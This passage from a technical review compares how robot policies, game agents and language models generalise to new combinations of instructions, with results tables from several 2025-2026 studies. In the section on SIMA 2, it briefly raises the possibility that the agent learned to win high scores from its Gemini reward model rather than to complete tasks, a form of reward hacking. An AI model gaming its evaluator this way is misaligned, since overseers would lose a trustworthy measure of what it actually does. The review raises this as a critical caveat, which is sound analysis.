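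| Exactly correct answers (%) | Llama, supervised | Llama, reward | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new query structures | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

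Reward training scored higher in all twelve comparisons, but mostly by one to four points. A more detailed reward, with partial credit for using the right parts and structure, gave similar results overall. On longer SCAN commands, it raised Llama's score further, to 23.4%, which is still close to the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni's much smaller networks achieved in 2017.

Fu and Liu also measured how often at least one of several sampled answers was correct. On longer SCAN commands, reward training with the simple reward raised success on the first answer from 11.0% to 18.6%. With ten answers, at least one was correct 23.77% of the time after supervised training and 23.81% after reward training. The supervised model could already produce nearly all of these correct answers, and reward training mainly made them more likely to come first. This helps an agent, which often can't undo a wrong action.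 But the result also suggests that reward training does little for combinations that the model never gets right by chance.

In environments where the agent acts, the comparison is less consistent. *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding*, the later version of the coloured-tile study by Cao, Wang and colleagues, lists training success for PPO and behavioural cloning on seven grid-world tasks. PPO did better on three of them and cloning on four. PPO scored 94.9% to cloning's 65.8% on a task about picking up objects, but 46.2% to cloning's 63.7% on one about finding them. These scores are for familiar pairs of colour and effect, so they measure how well each method learned, not how well it generalised.

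Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) make the closest comparison for robots in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a VLA called OpenVLA on simulated tasks with either demonstrations or PPO. They also tried a guided version of PPO that penalised the model for moving away from the action probabilities of the model trained on demonstrations, with the penalty shrinking to zero during training.

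| Success (%) | Familiar tasks | New language | New images | New conditions for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 82 | 60 | 74 | 46 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75 | 62 | 65 | 67 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| Guided PPO, 1 million steps | 93 | 76 | 76 | 79 |

After two million steps, PPO scored 15 points higher than training on demonstrations when the language was new. But it also scored 10 points higher on familiar tasks, so most of that lead may come from better handling of objects. The lead was 36 points when the conditions for acting changed, which fits the idea that trial and error mainly teaches a robot to cope with awkward situations. Poyarkov and colleagues ran each method with only one or two training seeds, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

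The apparent benefit of reward training also depends on the supervised model it is compared with. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, the study that Poyarkov and colleagues built on, supervised training averaged about 55% across the new conditions and PPO about 75%. Poyarkov and colleagues raised the supervised average to 62% by training on 2,000 demonstrations instead of 16,000 and stopping much earlier. Some of the original gap therefore came from a poorly tuned supervised model.

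The "new language" score is a single average, so it can't show whether PPO helped with new combinations in particular. A direct test could use two objects and two places to put them. Researchers would train the same model with demonstrations and with PPO on three of the four pairings, then ask for the fourth in familiar wording, with both objects and both places in view. They would also need to record which object the robot reached for and where it took it, because a higher success rate could again come from a better grip.

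## How many combinations training must cover

Training on three of four pairings is easy, but with more parts there are soon too many combinations to collect demonstrations or run training episodes for all of them. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few combinations a robot needs to train on to perform the rest.

In the main task, pick-place-press, a simulated arm picks up one of four objects, puts it into one of four containers and presses one of four buttons, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The policy learns by imitating a motion planner's demonstrations. Its instruction consists of three codes, one each for the object, container and button, so the experiments test recombination without also requiring the policy to read sentences.

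### Three ways a test can differ from training

Wang and colleagues first derive an upper limit on how much worse the policy's average prediction error, or loss, can be in testing than in training. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. An instruction *l* consists of one part *lᵢ* and the remaining parts *l₋ᵢ*. The situation *z* is what the cameras and the robot's sensors record, *a* is the action, and M is the largest possible loss. The gap is at most M times the sum of three terms:

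- New parts: ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖₁
- New combinations of parts: the average of ‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖₁
- New situations or actions under the same instruction: the average of ‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖₁

The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The sum is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. Both averages are over the training distribution.

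In the proof, the probability of a test example factors as q(lᵢ) × q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) × q(z, a | l). Replacing these factors one at a time with their training counterparts changes the average loss at each step by at most M times the matching term.

Suppose the robot trains on only four tasks, the "diagonal" set, in which object 1 goes with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. Every part appears equally often, so the first term is zero. But for object 1, a single pairing of container and button has probability 1 in training, while each of the 16 possible pairings has probability 1/16 in a test on all 64 tasks. The second term is therefore 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875.

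The three terms are a useful list of possible causes, but they can't predict a score. The loss always lies between 0 and M, so the gap can't exceed M, and a limit of 1.875 × M adds no information. A well-chosen set of 16 tasks greatly improves the robot's success but lowers the second term only to 1.5, which is still above 1. The terms compare sets of data, so they don't show whether the network has learned to treat the parts separately.

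### A policy that sees only the current step

One way to remove the second term is to give the policy only the part of the instruction it needs now. Wang and colleagues call this a stage-wise modular policy:

π(a | z, l_σ(z))

Here σ(z) is the current stage. While the robot is reaching for an object, its policy receives only the object code, so an unfamiliar button code can't affect it. The limit for each stage then has only two terms, one for new parts and one for new situations or actions given the current part.

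However, something has to identify the stage, and in the experiments a hand-written tracker did this using the exact positions of the robot, objects and containers. Earlier steps also affect what the robot sees later. For example, when the robot reaches for a button, an object may be in a container that never held it during training.

The bigger loss is that the policy can't use an instruction about another step, even when the current action depends on it. This would often happen with strategy lists. "Fetch the key before going to the door" belongs to one stage, but "keep two tiles away from the balls" applies throughout, so a selector would have to pass on several items at once, and the policy would again have to combine them.

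### Sixteen tasks instead of sixty-four

In the main comparison, the policy received the whole instruction. The researchers varied the number of training tasks and kept the total number of demonstrations the same. Every object, container and button appeared in training at least once.

| Training tasks | Loss on trained tasks | Loss on held-out tasks | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00648 | 0.03421 | 0.83% |
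| 8 | 0.00663 | 0.01548 | 23.93% |
| 16 | 0.00667 | 0.00756 | 82.29% |

The loss on trained tasks barely changed, so anyone who monitored only that number would have missed the difference completely.

Wang and colleagues examined pairs of task elements to find out what the larger training sets contributed. Each task contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, and container and button. Across 55 training sets, agents generally succeeded more often on held-out tasks when more of the pairs had appeared in training, even when the number of training tasks was the same. The effect was strongest with 12 training tasks or fewer.

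There are 48 possible pairs (16 of each kind), and each task covers three, so covering them all takes at least 16 tasks. A set that covers each pair exactly once is called orthogonal. The table shows one such set. Each cell is a training task, and the letter is the button to press.

| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Object 2 | B | C | D | A |
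| Object 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Object 4 | D | A | B | C |

Each button appears once in every row and once in every column. "Object 1, container 1, button B" is not in the set, but every pair within it is. Object 1 goes into container 1 in the first cell, object 1 goes with button B in the cell to its right, and container 1 goes with button B in the cell below.

After training on an orthogonal set of 16 tasks, the robot succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. Training on all 64 tasks gave 78.6%. When demonstrations were scarce, the orthogonal set did better than the full set, probably because there were more demonstrations for each training task.

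This is strong evidence that the robot didn't need to see every combination. It is weaker evidence for the exact design, because 16 tasks chosen at random would cover about 33 of the 48 pairs on average. In a test with human demonstrations, the robot trained on 9 of 27 tasks and succeeded in 11.67% of attempts at those and 12.96% of attempts at the other 18. The two rates are close, as the theory would suggest, but the test provides little evidence about generalisation because the robot usually failed even at the tasks it had trained on.

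None of these policies learned from rewards. In reward training, someone still has to choose which instructions the agent practises, but adding a combination in a simulator requires only a reward function that can check it, not a new demonstration. More mixing doesn't always help. The *Horizon* agent got worse when every training episode combined all 18 style weights.

### Missing skill or missing connection?

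The robot trained on the diagonal set did well on its four tasks but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the others. After those first 100,000 training steps, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success rate on the tasks outside the diagonal set rose to 54.7%. A robot trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse.

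The researchers conclude that the robot already knew how to grasp, place and press but had failed to connect new instructions to those skills, which they call a failure of steering. One demonstration per task does seem too little to teach the skills themselves. But the new demonstrations also contained new movements, such as carrying object 1 to container 2, so they could have taught more than the meaning of the codes. ReSteer's added examples could also have taught more than the meaning of the instructions.

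The stage-wise policy provides better evidence. After training on few combinations, it performed well on held-out tasks as long as the tracker gave it the right code at each stage. It must therefore have learned most of the skill it needed from the sparse demonstrations.

The robot had seen every task once by then, so the 54.7% also does not measure success on unseen combinations. Fine-tuning on the 16 orthogonal tasks, which leaves most of the 64 unseen, showed a similar trend. With 16 or 32 extra demonstrations, orthogonal sets led to higher held-out success than random ones. However, fine-tuning lowered success on the original four tasks. It also worsened the performance of a robot that had already trained on an orthogonal set, perhaps because that robot overfitted to the 64 new demonstrations.

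### When one step depends on another

In pick-place-press, the right button doesn't depend on the object or the container, but Wang and colleagues also designed a second task whose steps depend on each other. The robot puts one object into a container and then a second object into a different container. The instruction names both objects and the second container but not the first container, so the robot has to avoid putting the first object in the container meant for the second.

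The researchers compared training sets of 12 tasks each, drawn from 36. One set covered all 12 pairings of the first object with the second container, and the others covered nine, six or four. As coverage of these pairings fell, the robot succeeded less often on held-out tasks and more often put the first object into the forbidden container. Success on the trained tasks rose, apparently because each pairing had more demonstrations, so choosing a set by that measure alone would have favoured the one that did worst on held-out tasks.

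Training therefore has to cover the combinations of parts that jointly determine the action. Covering every part separately, or many arbitrary pairs, is not enough. If the right action depended on three parts at once, even training on every pair could leave it undetermined. Wang and colleagues expect longer tasks to need some coverage of larger groups.

No training set could have solved this problem for the stage-wise policy, because it never received the second container's code during the first placement. The policy with the full instruction made far fewer forbidden placements, but something besides coverage still limited its success. In a simple pick-and-place test, leaving out the container's code reduced success from 71% to 50%, even though any container was then acceptable, so the robot had trouble learning from demonstrations with several valid choices.

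### Parts that robots learn unevenly

Covering all pairs equally assumes that a robot gives equal weight to each kind of word. *Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on six pretrained robot policies, again with imitation learning. The researchers fine-tuned each policy on demonstrations in which two features always occurred together. For example, the blue object was always a star and the red object always a cup. They then asked for a blue cup when only the blue star and red cup were present.

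When colour and object type conflicted in this way, about 79% of π0.5's classifiable choices followed the colour. Colour ranked first or joint first in all six policies, and size ranked last in five. The ranking exaggerates some differences because it counts only which feature wins each comparison, not by how much. In five of the six policies, colour and the action verb were almost evenly matched.

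Qi and colleagues then devoted more of their demonstrations to the features that robots neglected. When all five kinds of feature varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way worked better than 800 chosen by the other methods. But when only the verb and the size varied, π0.5 succeeded 51% of the time with this method and 68% of the time with randomly chosen combinations.

### Checking the parts before the combination

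If a robot fails at "inspect everything except object 2, and don't inspect object 3", it may have misunderstood one of the two conditions or failed to combine them. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) separates these cases by scoring a combination only after the model has handled each condition correctly on its own in the same situation.

The situations come from a real robot, but the study tested four general language models, which read a text description and choose from listed actions. It trained no policy and ran no episodes. Its combinations use three kinds of condition: excluding an object, forbidding an action on an object, and choosing a set number of objects.

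| Model | All combinations correct | Correct after every part succeeded alone |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 94.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.6% | 61.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.8% | 92.9% |

Three of the four models failed on some combinations even though they had handled every part. GLM-5 scores lower in the second column, even though that column leaves out the cases where it got a part wrong. This is probably because the column counts groups of four related instructions, and one mistake fails the whole group. Qwen's perfect score may rest on very few cases, since the paper doesn't report how many were eligible. Qwen got only 5% right when an instruction combined an exclusion with a prohibition.

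Many of the combinations are also easier than they look. Given an instruction to inspect exactly objects 3 and 4 and exclude object 2, a model could ignore the exclusion and still be correct. The *Horizon* test had the same weakness, since one request often produced both styles.

The method is worth copying for agents that are given lists of strategies, as long as the combinations require every item. Liu and colleagues also compared rewordings with changes of meaning. All four models were better at keeping a correct choice when the instruction was only reworded (66% to 96%) than at changing it when the meaning changed (47% to 84%).

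### Moving the robot to the right place

If a robot has the skills and picks the wrong one, it may be possible to correct the choice without retraining. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, do this for VLAs trained by imitation. They split the success of each step into two factors:

P(success) = P(reaches the right target) × P(completes the step, having reached it)

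A robot that reaches the right object 40% of the time and then completes the step 90% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts. Perfect targeting would raise this to 90%. The researchers' method, ReGuide, works on the first factor:

1. A separate module identifies the object and destination in the instruction and finds their positions.
2. ReGuide uses the policy's planned movements to predict where the gripper is going.
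3. If the gripper is heading for the wrong target, has an unsuitable angle or is making no progress, ReGuide moves it to a position from which the demonstrations usually began that step.
4. The original policy takes over again, while ReGuide keeps its movements within the range of the demonstrations.

Each of the 16 test tasks changed either the destination, the object or the surrounding scene of a LIBERO task. Four of them used an object the robot had never handled, so they tested a new object rather than a new combination of familiar elements.

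| Success on changed tasks | Policy alone | With ReGuide |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.0% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.0% | 70.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 13.0% | 69.1% |

Success on the original tasks changed by less than one point. These scores depend on exact positions from the simulator. When π0.5 used a perception system instead, it reached 87.5%. On a real robot arm, successes on recombined tasks and unseen objects rose from 15 to 90 out of 100.

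Two more experiments support the idea that the policy already had the skills. In the first, the researchers moved π0.5's gripper once to a good starting position near the right object, then let the policy act without further help. It grasped the object in 95.8% of attempts, compared with 64.5% from the normal start. In the second, they kept ReGuide but replaced the policy's actions after the first handover with a fixed routine of descending and closing the gripper. Overall success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%, so the policy was contributing much more than a simple grasp.

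In simulation, ReGuide took the identity of the object and destination directly from the task's specification, so it did not have to interpret the instruction. Its results are a good measure of how much a correct reading would help, but they do not show that the VLA became better at following text. Counterfactual action guidance, which only strengthens the effect of the text, raised π0.5's success from 39.0% to just 41.4%.

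ReGuide also handles only instructions about which object to move and where. It cannot represent an instruction such as "keep two tiles away from the balls". Someone could build a similar wrapper for a reward-trained agent, but the wrapper would have to take its reference positions from the agent's own successful episodes.

### Two, three and four requests to a language model

The robot experiments vary which combinations appear in training. Another approach is to teach a system how to combine requests, so that it can handle ones it has never seen together. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. Each model writes a single answer and has no environment to act in, so its output doesn't change the situation it faces next.

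The researchers chose 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, in lower case or in 10 to 50 words. For each behaviour they trained a steering token, a vector added to the input that makes the frozen model respond as if it had read the written instruction. They then trained one more vector, "and", on pairs of behaviours. They trained all the vectors to reproduce the model's own output under written instructions, without using rewards or human examples.

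The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every request. "Some new" means that at least one behaviour was absent from the training of "and".

| Success (%) | Two, familiar | Two, some new | Three, familiar | Three, some new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
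| Instructions, tokens and "and" | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The "and" vector was never trained on three behaviours together, so its 83.1% success shows that it generalised from two requests to three. The "some new" columns are harder to interpret. Success with written instructions also fell by 19 points between the first two columns, even though they involved no training on pairs. The held-out behaviours must therefore have been harder, which probably explains much of the drop with tokens too.

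Generalising from combinations of two behaviours to combinations of three didn't guarantee success with four. With a larger model and a fourth behaviour, answering in JSON (a structured data format), tokens with "and" succeeded 53.5% of the time and written instructions 64.4%. The best and worst token orders also differed by an average of 60 percentage points.

### A prediction for ten strategies

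What follows is inference, because none of these studies trained an agent by reward with a ten-item strategy list.

If each of ten items can be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible lists, ignoring order. Six of them are enough to cover every pair of items in all four combinations: both present, only the first, only the second, and neither. One list is empty, and each item goes into a different three of the other five. There are exactly ten ways to choose three lists from five, one for each item. Any two items then appear together in at least one list, each appears in some list without the other, and the empty list contains neither.

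Six lists would almost certainly be too few, because an agent could memorise them as six separate tasks. Wang and colleagues' orthogonal set contained a quarter of all the combinations, which here would be 256 of 1,024. A reasonable guess is that an agent would need dozens to a few hundred lists, with every pair recurring in many of them. An agent with built-in rules for combining skills, like CERLLA, might need fewer, provided its rules can represent the items.

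Training should include items that affect each other together in many rooms, and perhaps in groups of three with other items that change the route. For example, "finish within 25 steps" and "keep two tiles away from the balls" can conflict. The reward must also depend on whether the agent follows each item, however many lists the agent sees.

Following all ten at once will be much harder than following any one. If an agent obeyed each item 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would obey all ten in 60% of episodes. The real figure could be a lot lower. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave older language models up to ten writing instructions. Multiplying the individual success rates predicted the rate for all ten together with an average error of 34 percentage points when each instruction was tested alone, and 2 points when each was tested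 with the other nine present. In a related programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. This is another reason to test each strategy within the full list as well as alone.

Ten items is a short list for a language model. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, found that GPT-4o mini could apply about 37 simple word-replacement rules with 95% accuracy per replacement. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) estimated that performance starts to drop sharply at somewhere between about 46 and 104 rules for two newer models, depending partly on where the rules were in the prompt. An agent built on such a model is more likely to have trouble with conflicts between strategies, or with carrying them out, than with the length of the list. A small network trained from scratch starts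 without this ability to follow many instructions at once.

A simple experiment could test the main prediction: train an agent on a few dozen lists with a reward that checks every item, then test it on new lists of equal length that differ in how many of their pairs appeared in training. Success should rise with the number of familiar pairs. If it doesn't, the pattern from pick-place-press probably doesn't hold for reward-trained agents with strategy lists.

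## Tests of large general-purpose agents

Wang and colleagues knew exactly which of the 64 combinations in pick-place-press their robot had practised. The largest agents learn from many robots, games and websites at once, so nobody can list the combinations they have practised. But these agents also train on far more varied text than a robot fine-tuned on one benchmark, and their developers report that they follow unfamiliar instructions much better.

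### Labels for speed, quality and mistakes

In April 2026 the company Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a VLA with about five billion parameters. Earlier models in the π0 family mostly received a short description of the task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) added several other kinds of information to the prompt, so that it also describes how the robot did the task. Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, so the model can work with whichever parts a user provides.

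| Part of the prompt | Example | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | 7.5% of examples |
| Speed | 8,000 steps for the whole episode | about 19% |
| Quality | 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | about 19% |
| Mistake in this part of the episode | false | about 19% |
| Subgoal images | how the scene should look shortly | 75% |

Subgoal images are left out so often because they make training too easy. If an image shows where the gripper will be in a few seconds, the network only has to work out the movement in between. Always including the images would probably also have created another visual shortcut, since the network could have performed the task with little use of the words.

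The labels for speed, quality and mistakes allow the model to learn from bad examples. Its training data include clumsy demonstrations, failures and attempts by earlier robots. Suppose half the recordings show a robot folding a shirt in 2,000 steps and half in 4,000. A speed label lets the network learn both speeds and produce the faster one on request, instead of learning only a mixture of the two. In tests, the researchers always asked for a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the recorded episodes matched.

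Some of the recordings came from π\*0.6, a set of models the company had trained by reinforcement learning to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. π0.7 learned to copy these recordings and received no rewards. It succeeded about as often as the reward-trained specialists, and it completed more boxes and more of the hardest laundry per hour. Copying is a useful way to pass on skills learned from rewards, but this experiment doesn't test whether rewards would teach a robot to follow text.

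Versions of π0.7 without the labels, or without the recordings of earlier models' attempts, did worse on all of these tasks. The researchers also trained eight laundry models from scratch, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the human demonstrations or all of them, each with and without labels. Adding lower-quality demonstrations kept improving the performance of models trained with labels, but could worsen that of models trained without them.

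The labels clearly help the model sort its examples. They are also how-level instructions, and an edit test could change the speed label from 2,000 to 4,000 and time the robot. But Ai and colleagues always requested fast, careful work, so their results don't show how closely the robot's speed follows the label. They also amplified the labels' effect with the same formula as counterfactual action guidance, at strengths equivalent to an ω of 2.3 to 3.2. The labels may have a weaker effect without this amplification.

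### Instructions that go against a habit

The broadest test of instruction-following took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received a sequence of three to six instructions about tidying, opening furniture or cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6. In a separate test, all three models could handle plain instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was better with unusual ones, such as a request for the object someone would use to eat soup.

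Two other tasks come closer to an edit test. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. For "Reverse Bussing", the researchers asked for the opposite, with seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of rubbish on the table. The robot earned a point for each object it put in the requested place. Unlike on many of the benchmarks, a robot that ignored the instruction and sorted the objects as in training would score zero. The earlier models struggled, and π0.7 did far better.

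"Reverse Fridge to Microwave" asked the robot to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the company had collected data only in the other direction. The scoring is more lenient here because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot could score 4 without touching the plate.

π0.7 needed subgoal images to do well on the microwave task. A separate image model, built on one with 14 billion parameters, read the instruction and drew what the robot's cameras should see next. The robot then moved to match the picture. This resembles the football system, in which an interpreter turned each sentence into numbers. The whole system followed the instruction, but much of the reading took place outside the robot policy.

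These results look very different from those of Fang and colleagues, whose π0.5 continued the old task in 60.9% of runs after the instruction changed. More varied text may explain some of the difference. But their π0.5 had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, where most scenes have only one task, while π0.7 was not fine-tuned on particular tasks. Fine-tuning π0.7 on LIBERO and repeating the same tests would show whether it still follows instructions or, like π0.5, often continues the old task.

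### Coaching a robot through a new task

π0.7 could do some short new tasks immediately, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press or spinning a desk fan. Longer ones needed help. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own account of the model, describes what happened when researchers told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

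Ai and colleagues tested coaching on three tasks, which were loading an air fryer, emptying one and toasting a bagel. The earlier models did very badly even with a coach, while π0.7 made good progress on all three tasks and did even better with subgoal images. Across the project, success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

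The human coach decided that the door had to open before the potato went in, and the robot had to follow one short instruction at a time. This is good evidence that the robot can be steered, because its behaviour changed with each instruction, but weaker evidence that it can combine familiar skills into a new task by itself. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second model that issues the instructions. On five tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with a live coach, and nobody had to record any new movements.

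The results can also depend heavily on how someone explains the task. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, a researcher named Shi recalls an early air-fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of work on the explanation. This would show that the robot was very sensitive to paraphrasing if the new text only reworded the old one, but it is less worrying if the new text added missing steps. In either case, the team got 95% with the best explanation it found by trial on that task, and a new user's first attempt could go much worse.

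One experiment gives more direct evidence about the effect of varied training data. The researchers retrained the model without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and trained another version without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. This fits the results on pairwise coverage, where the choice of training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show which tasks or combinations made the difference.

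### Commands at several levels of detail

π0.7 received richer text along with new data, new robots and a larger prompt, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the text. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, changed mainly the text. They started with the Bridge robot recordings, which had about 38,000 ordinary task labels, and used a set of vision and language models to write nearly two million commands for them. There are six styles.

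| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" |
| Motion | "move left" |
| Gripper trace | move from one pixel of the camera image to another |
| Point | grasp the object at a given pixel |
| Combination | move left from one pixel to the carrot at another |

The researchers trained the robots by imitation, replacing the usual label for each frame with a randomly chosen command. They call these robots Steerable Policies.

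To test what such a robot could do with perfect guidance, a person gave the commands. The person watched a real robot arm and could interrupt it with a new command, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands, which prevented them from driving the arm directly. Some tasks were familiar, and others involved new movements, positions or objects. With all six styles of command available, the robot's success rate was close to 100%. With only one style, the rate was lower, but still higher than when the robot received just the usual task label.

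The best style depended on the task. Pointing and traces worked best with unfamiliar objects, because the robot could grasp an object without having learned its name. Motions worked best for tasks about spatial relations and were the best single style overall. Task and subtask commands were not the best in any category, but they were reliable for familiar steps, such as reaching for an object from the training data.

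This explains why free choice nearly saturated the benchmark. When one kind of command failed, the person could see the failure and try another that didn't depend on the same knowledge. The score therefore depends partly on the person's eyesight, planning and corrections, and it doesn't show that the robot could complete the same tasks from a single sentence. Like the ReGuide experiments, the result does show that a robot can have most of the skills it needs and still fail because it chooses the wrong target.

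When told to "move left", the robot also tended to move left towards an object rather than simply to the left. This probably helps in ordinary tasks, because most useful movements end at an object. But someone who wanted the gripper to stop in empty space would see it as a steering error.

A language model can partly replace the person giving commands. The researchers gave Gemini 3.0 the camera images, the history of its commands and a description of each command style, and let it issue a new command every 20 steps. On tasks with several stages, it did better with the full range of styles than with subtasks alone. In one run, the robot moved towards the wrong banana of two after a pointing command, so Gemini switched to a motion command that took the arm to the right side of the table.

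Park and colleagues also added detailed text to Bridge recordings. Their robots learned to move in the stated direction but did not succeed much more often. Several things could explain the difference in results. Their method had no way to specify a point in the image. They also tested ordinary pick-and-place tasks, while many of the tasks here involved objects or arrangements that the standard robot handled badly. And a person who can watch and correct the robot chooses better commands than the small model that gave advice in their live test. Detailed training text may therefore help only if someone chooses the right command.

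### New games and new instructions

SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, is a better test of reward training because part of its training used rewards that depended on the text. The agent plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and controlling a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, describes two main stages of training:

1. Supervised training taught a small Gemini model to copy human players who were following instructions. A smaller set of examples also included reasoning and dialogue that a larger Gemini model had written.
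2. Online reinforcement learning gave the agent a saved game, an instruction and a reward if a program confirmed that it had carried out the instruction. Some tasks had extra rewards for following instructions more closely.

It isn't clear how much the rewards contributed, because the paper doesn't compare the agent's performance on the games before and after reinforcement learning. It makes that comparison on tests of coding, mathematics and science, to check how much of Gemini's general ability survived. Without any training on the games, the small Gemini model succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7%. The SIMA Team concluded that general training on text and images doesn't produce the ability to do these tasks. That was true of those models in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo show that a language model without robot training can now control a simulated robot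 better than specialised policies.

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players with the same time limits. It did best at interacting with objects and worst at combat and gathering resources. The SIMA Team calls all the test tasks held-out, but it describes only the saved game from which each task starts as missing from training, so the instructions may have been familiar.

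The SIMA Team also measured success in two games that were absent from the agent's gameplay training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game, and the other was Minecraft, tested with 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, it completed 26 of the 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 completed two. Each type had 15 starting worlds, so if one success was enough for a type to count as completed, an agent could complete 26 types with a success rate of only 3.5%. The tasks were also hard for people who had never played these games, who succeeded on their first attempts in roughly 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks.

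Following familiar instructions in a new game and following new combinations of instructions are different abilities, and an agent could easily have one without the other. Suppose an agent has learned to find campfires and to chop down trees in one game. Asking it to find a campfire in another game tests whether it recognises a campfire that looks different. Asking it to chop down only the trees near a campfire in the original game tests whether it can combine two familiar ideas.

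Most of the measured results for SIMA 2 are about new games. Its examples of unusual instructions are mostly rewordings, such as French sentences, an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji, or "the house colored like a ripe tomato". A few are closer to new combinations, such as one in which the agent went upstairs, turned left into a room with a tentacle and fetched a headset from the end of the hall. These are individual demonstrations, reported without a success rate or a list of the combinations the agent had trained on.

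Some of the automatic tests measure steerability during an episode by giving the agent a new instruction each time it completes the previous one. The agent has to complete the whole sequence. Other tests require it to stop acting once it has finished, so an agent that carried on with its usual routine would fail. These tests never change an instruction halfway through a task, which caused the most trouble for the robots in the *ReSteer* experiments. The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because human players received all the steps at the start.

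The SIMA Team then let the agent practise in ASKA, with one Gemini model setting tasks and another scoring videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent initially reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. These scores came from the same model that had provided the rewards, so the agent may partly have learned to get high scores from that model rather than to complete the tasks. The learned reward models in *CriticHack* couldn't reliably distinguish the top drawer from the middle one. However, when people directed the trained agent through the game, it got much further than before, building a shelter within an hour.

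In another experiment, the agent trained on finding things in artificial city scenes and was then tested in natural landscapes. It also improved in most of the natural scenes. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can carry over to new places, but the instructions in both sets of scenes were mainly about navigating to something.

### Combining requests for humanoid robots

In October 2026, Gao, Yan and colleagues introduced RoboSteer in *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* (2026). It tests models that generate whole-body movements for humanoid robots from text, speech, video or other inputs. The benchmark has three levels:

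- **Conditional steering** asks for a movement, or for the missing part of one.
- **Constraint steering** adds a requirement, such as moving twice as fast, turning left or keeping the arms still.
- **Compositional steering** gives a series of requests in different forms, such as copying a video and then following a sentence.

About 82% of the 773,716 tasks are at the first level and only 1% are at the third, where tasks average more than four requests.

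The score starts with basic quality:

basic quality = 1000 × exp(−0.3 × F − 1.6 × D)

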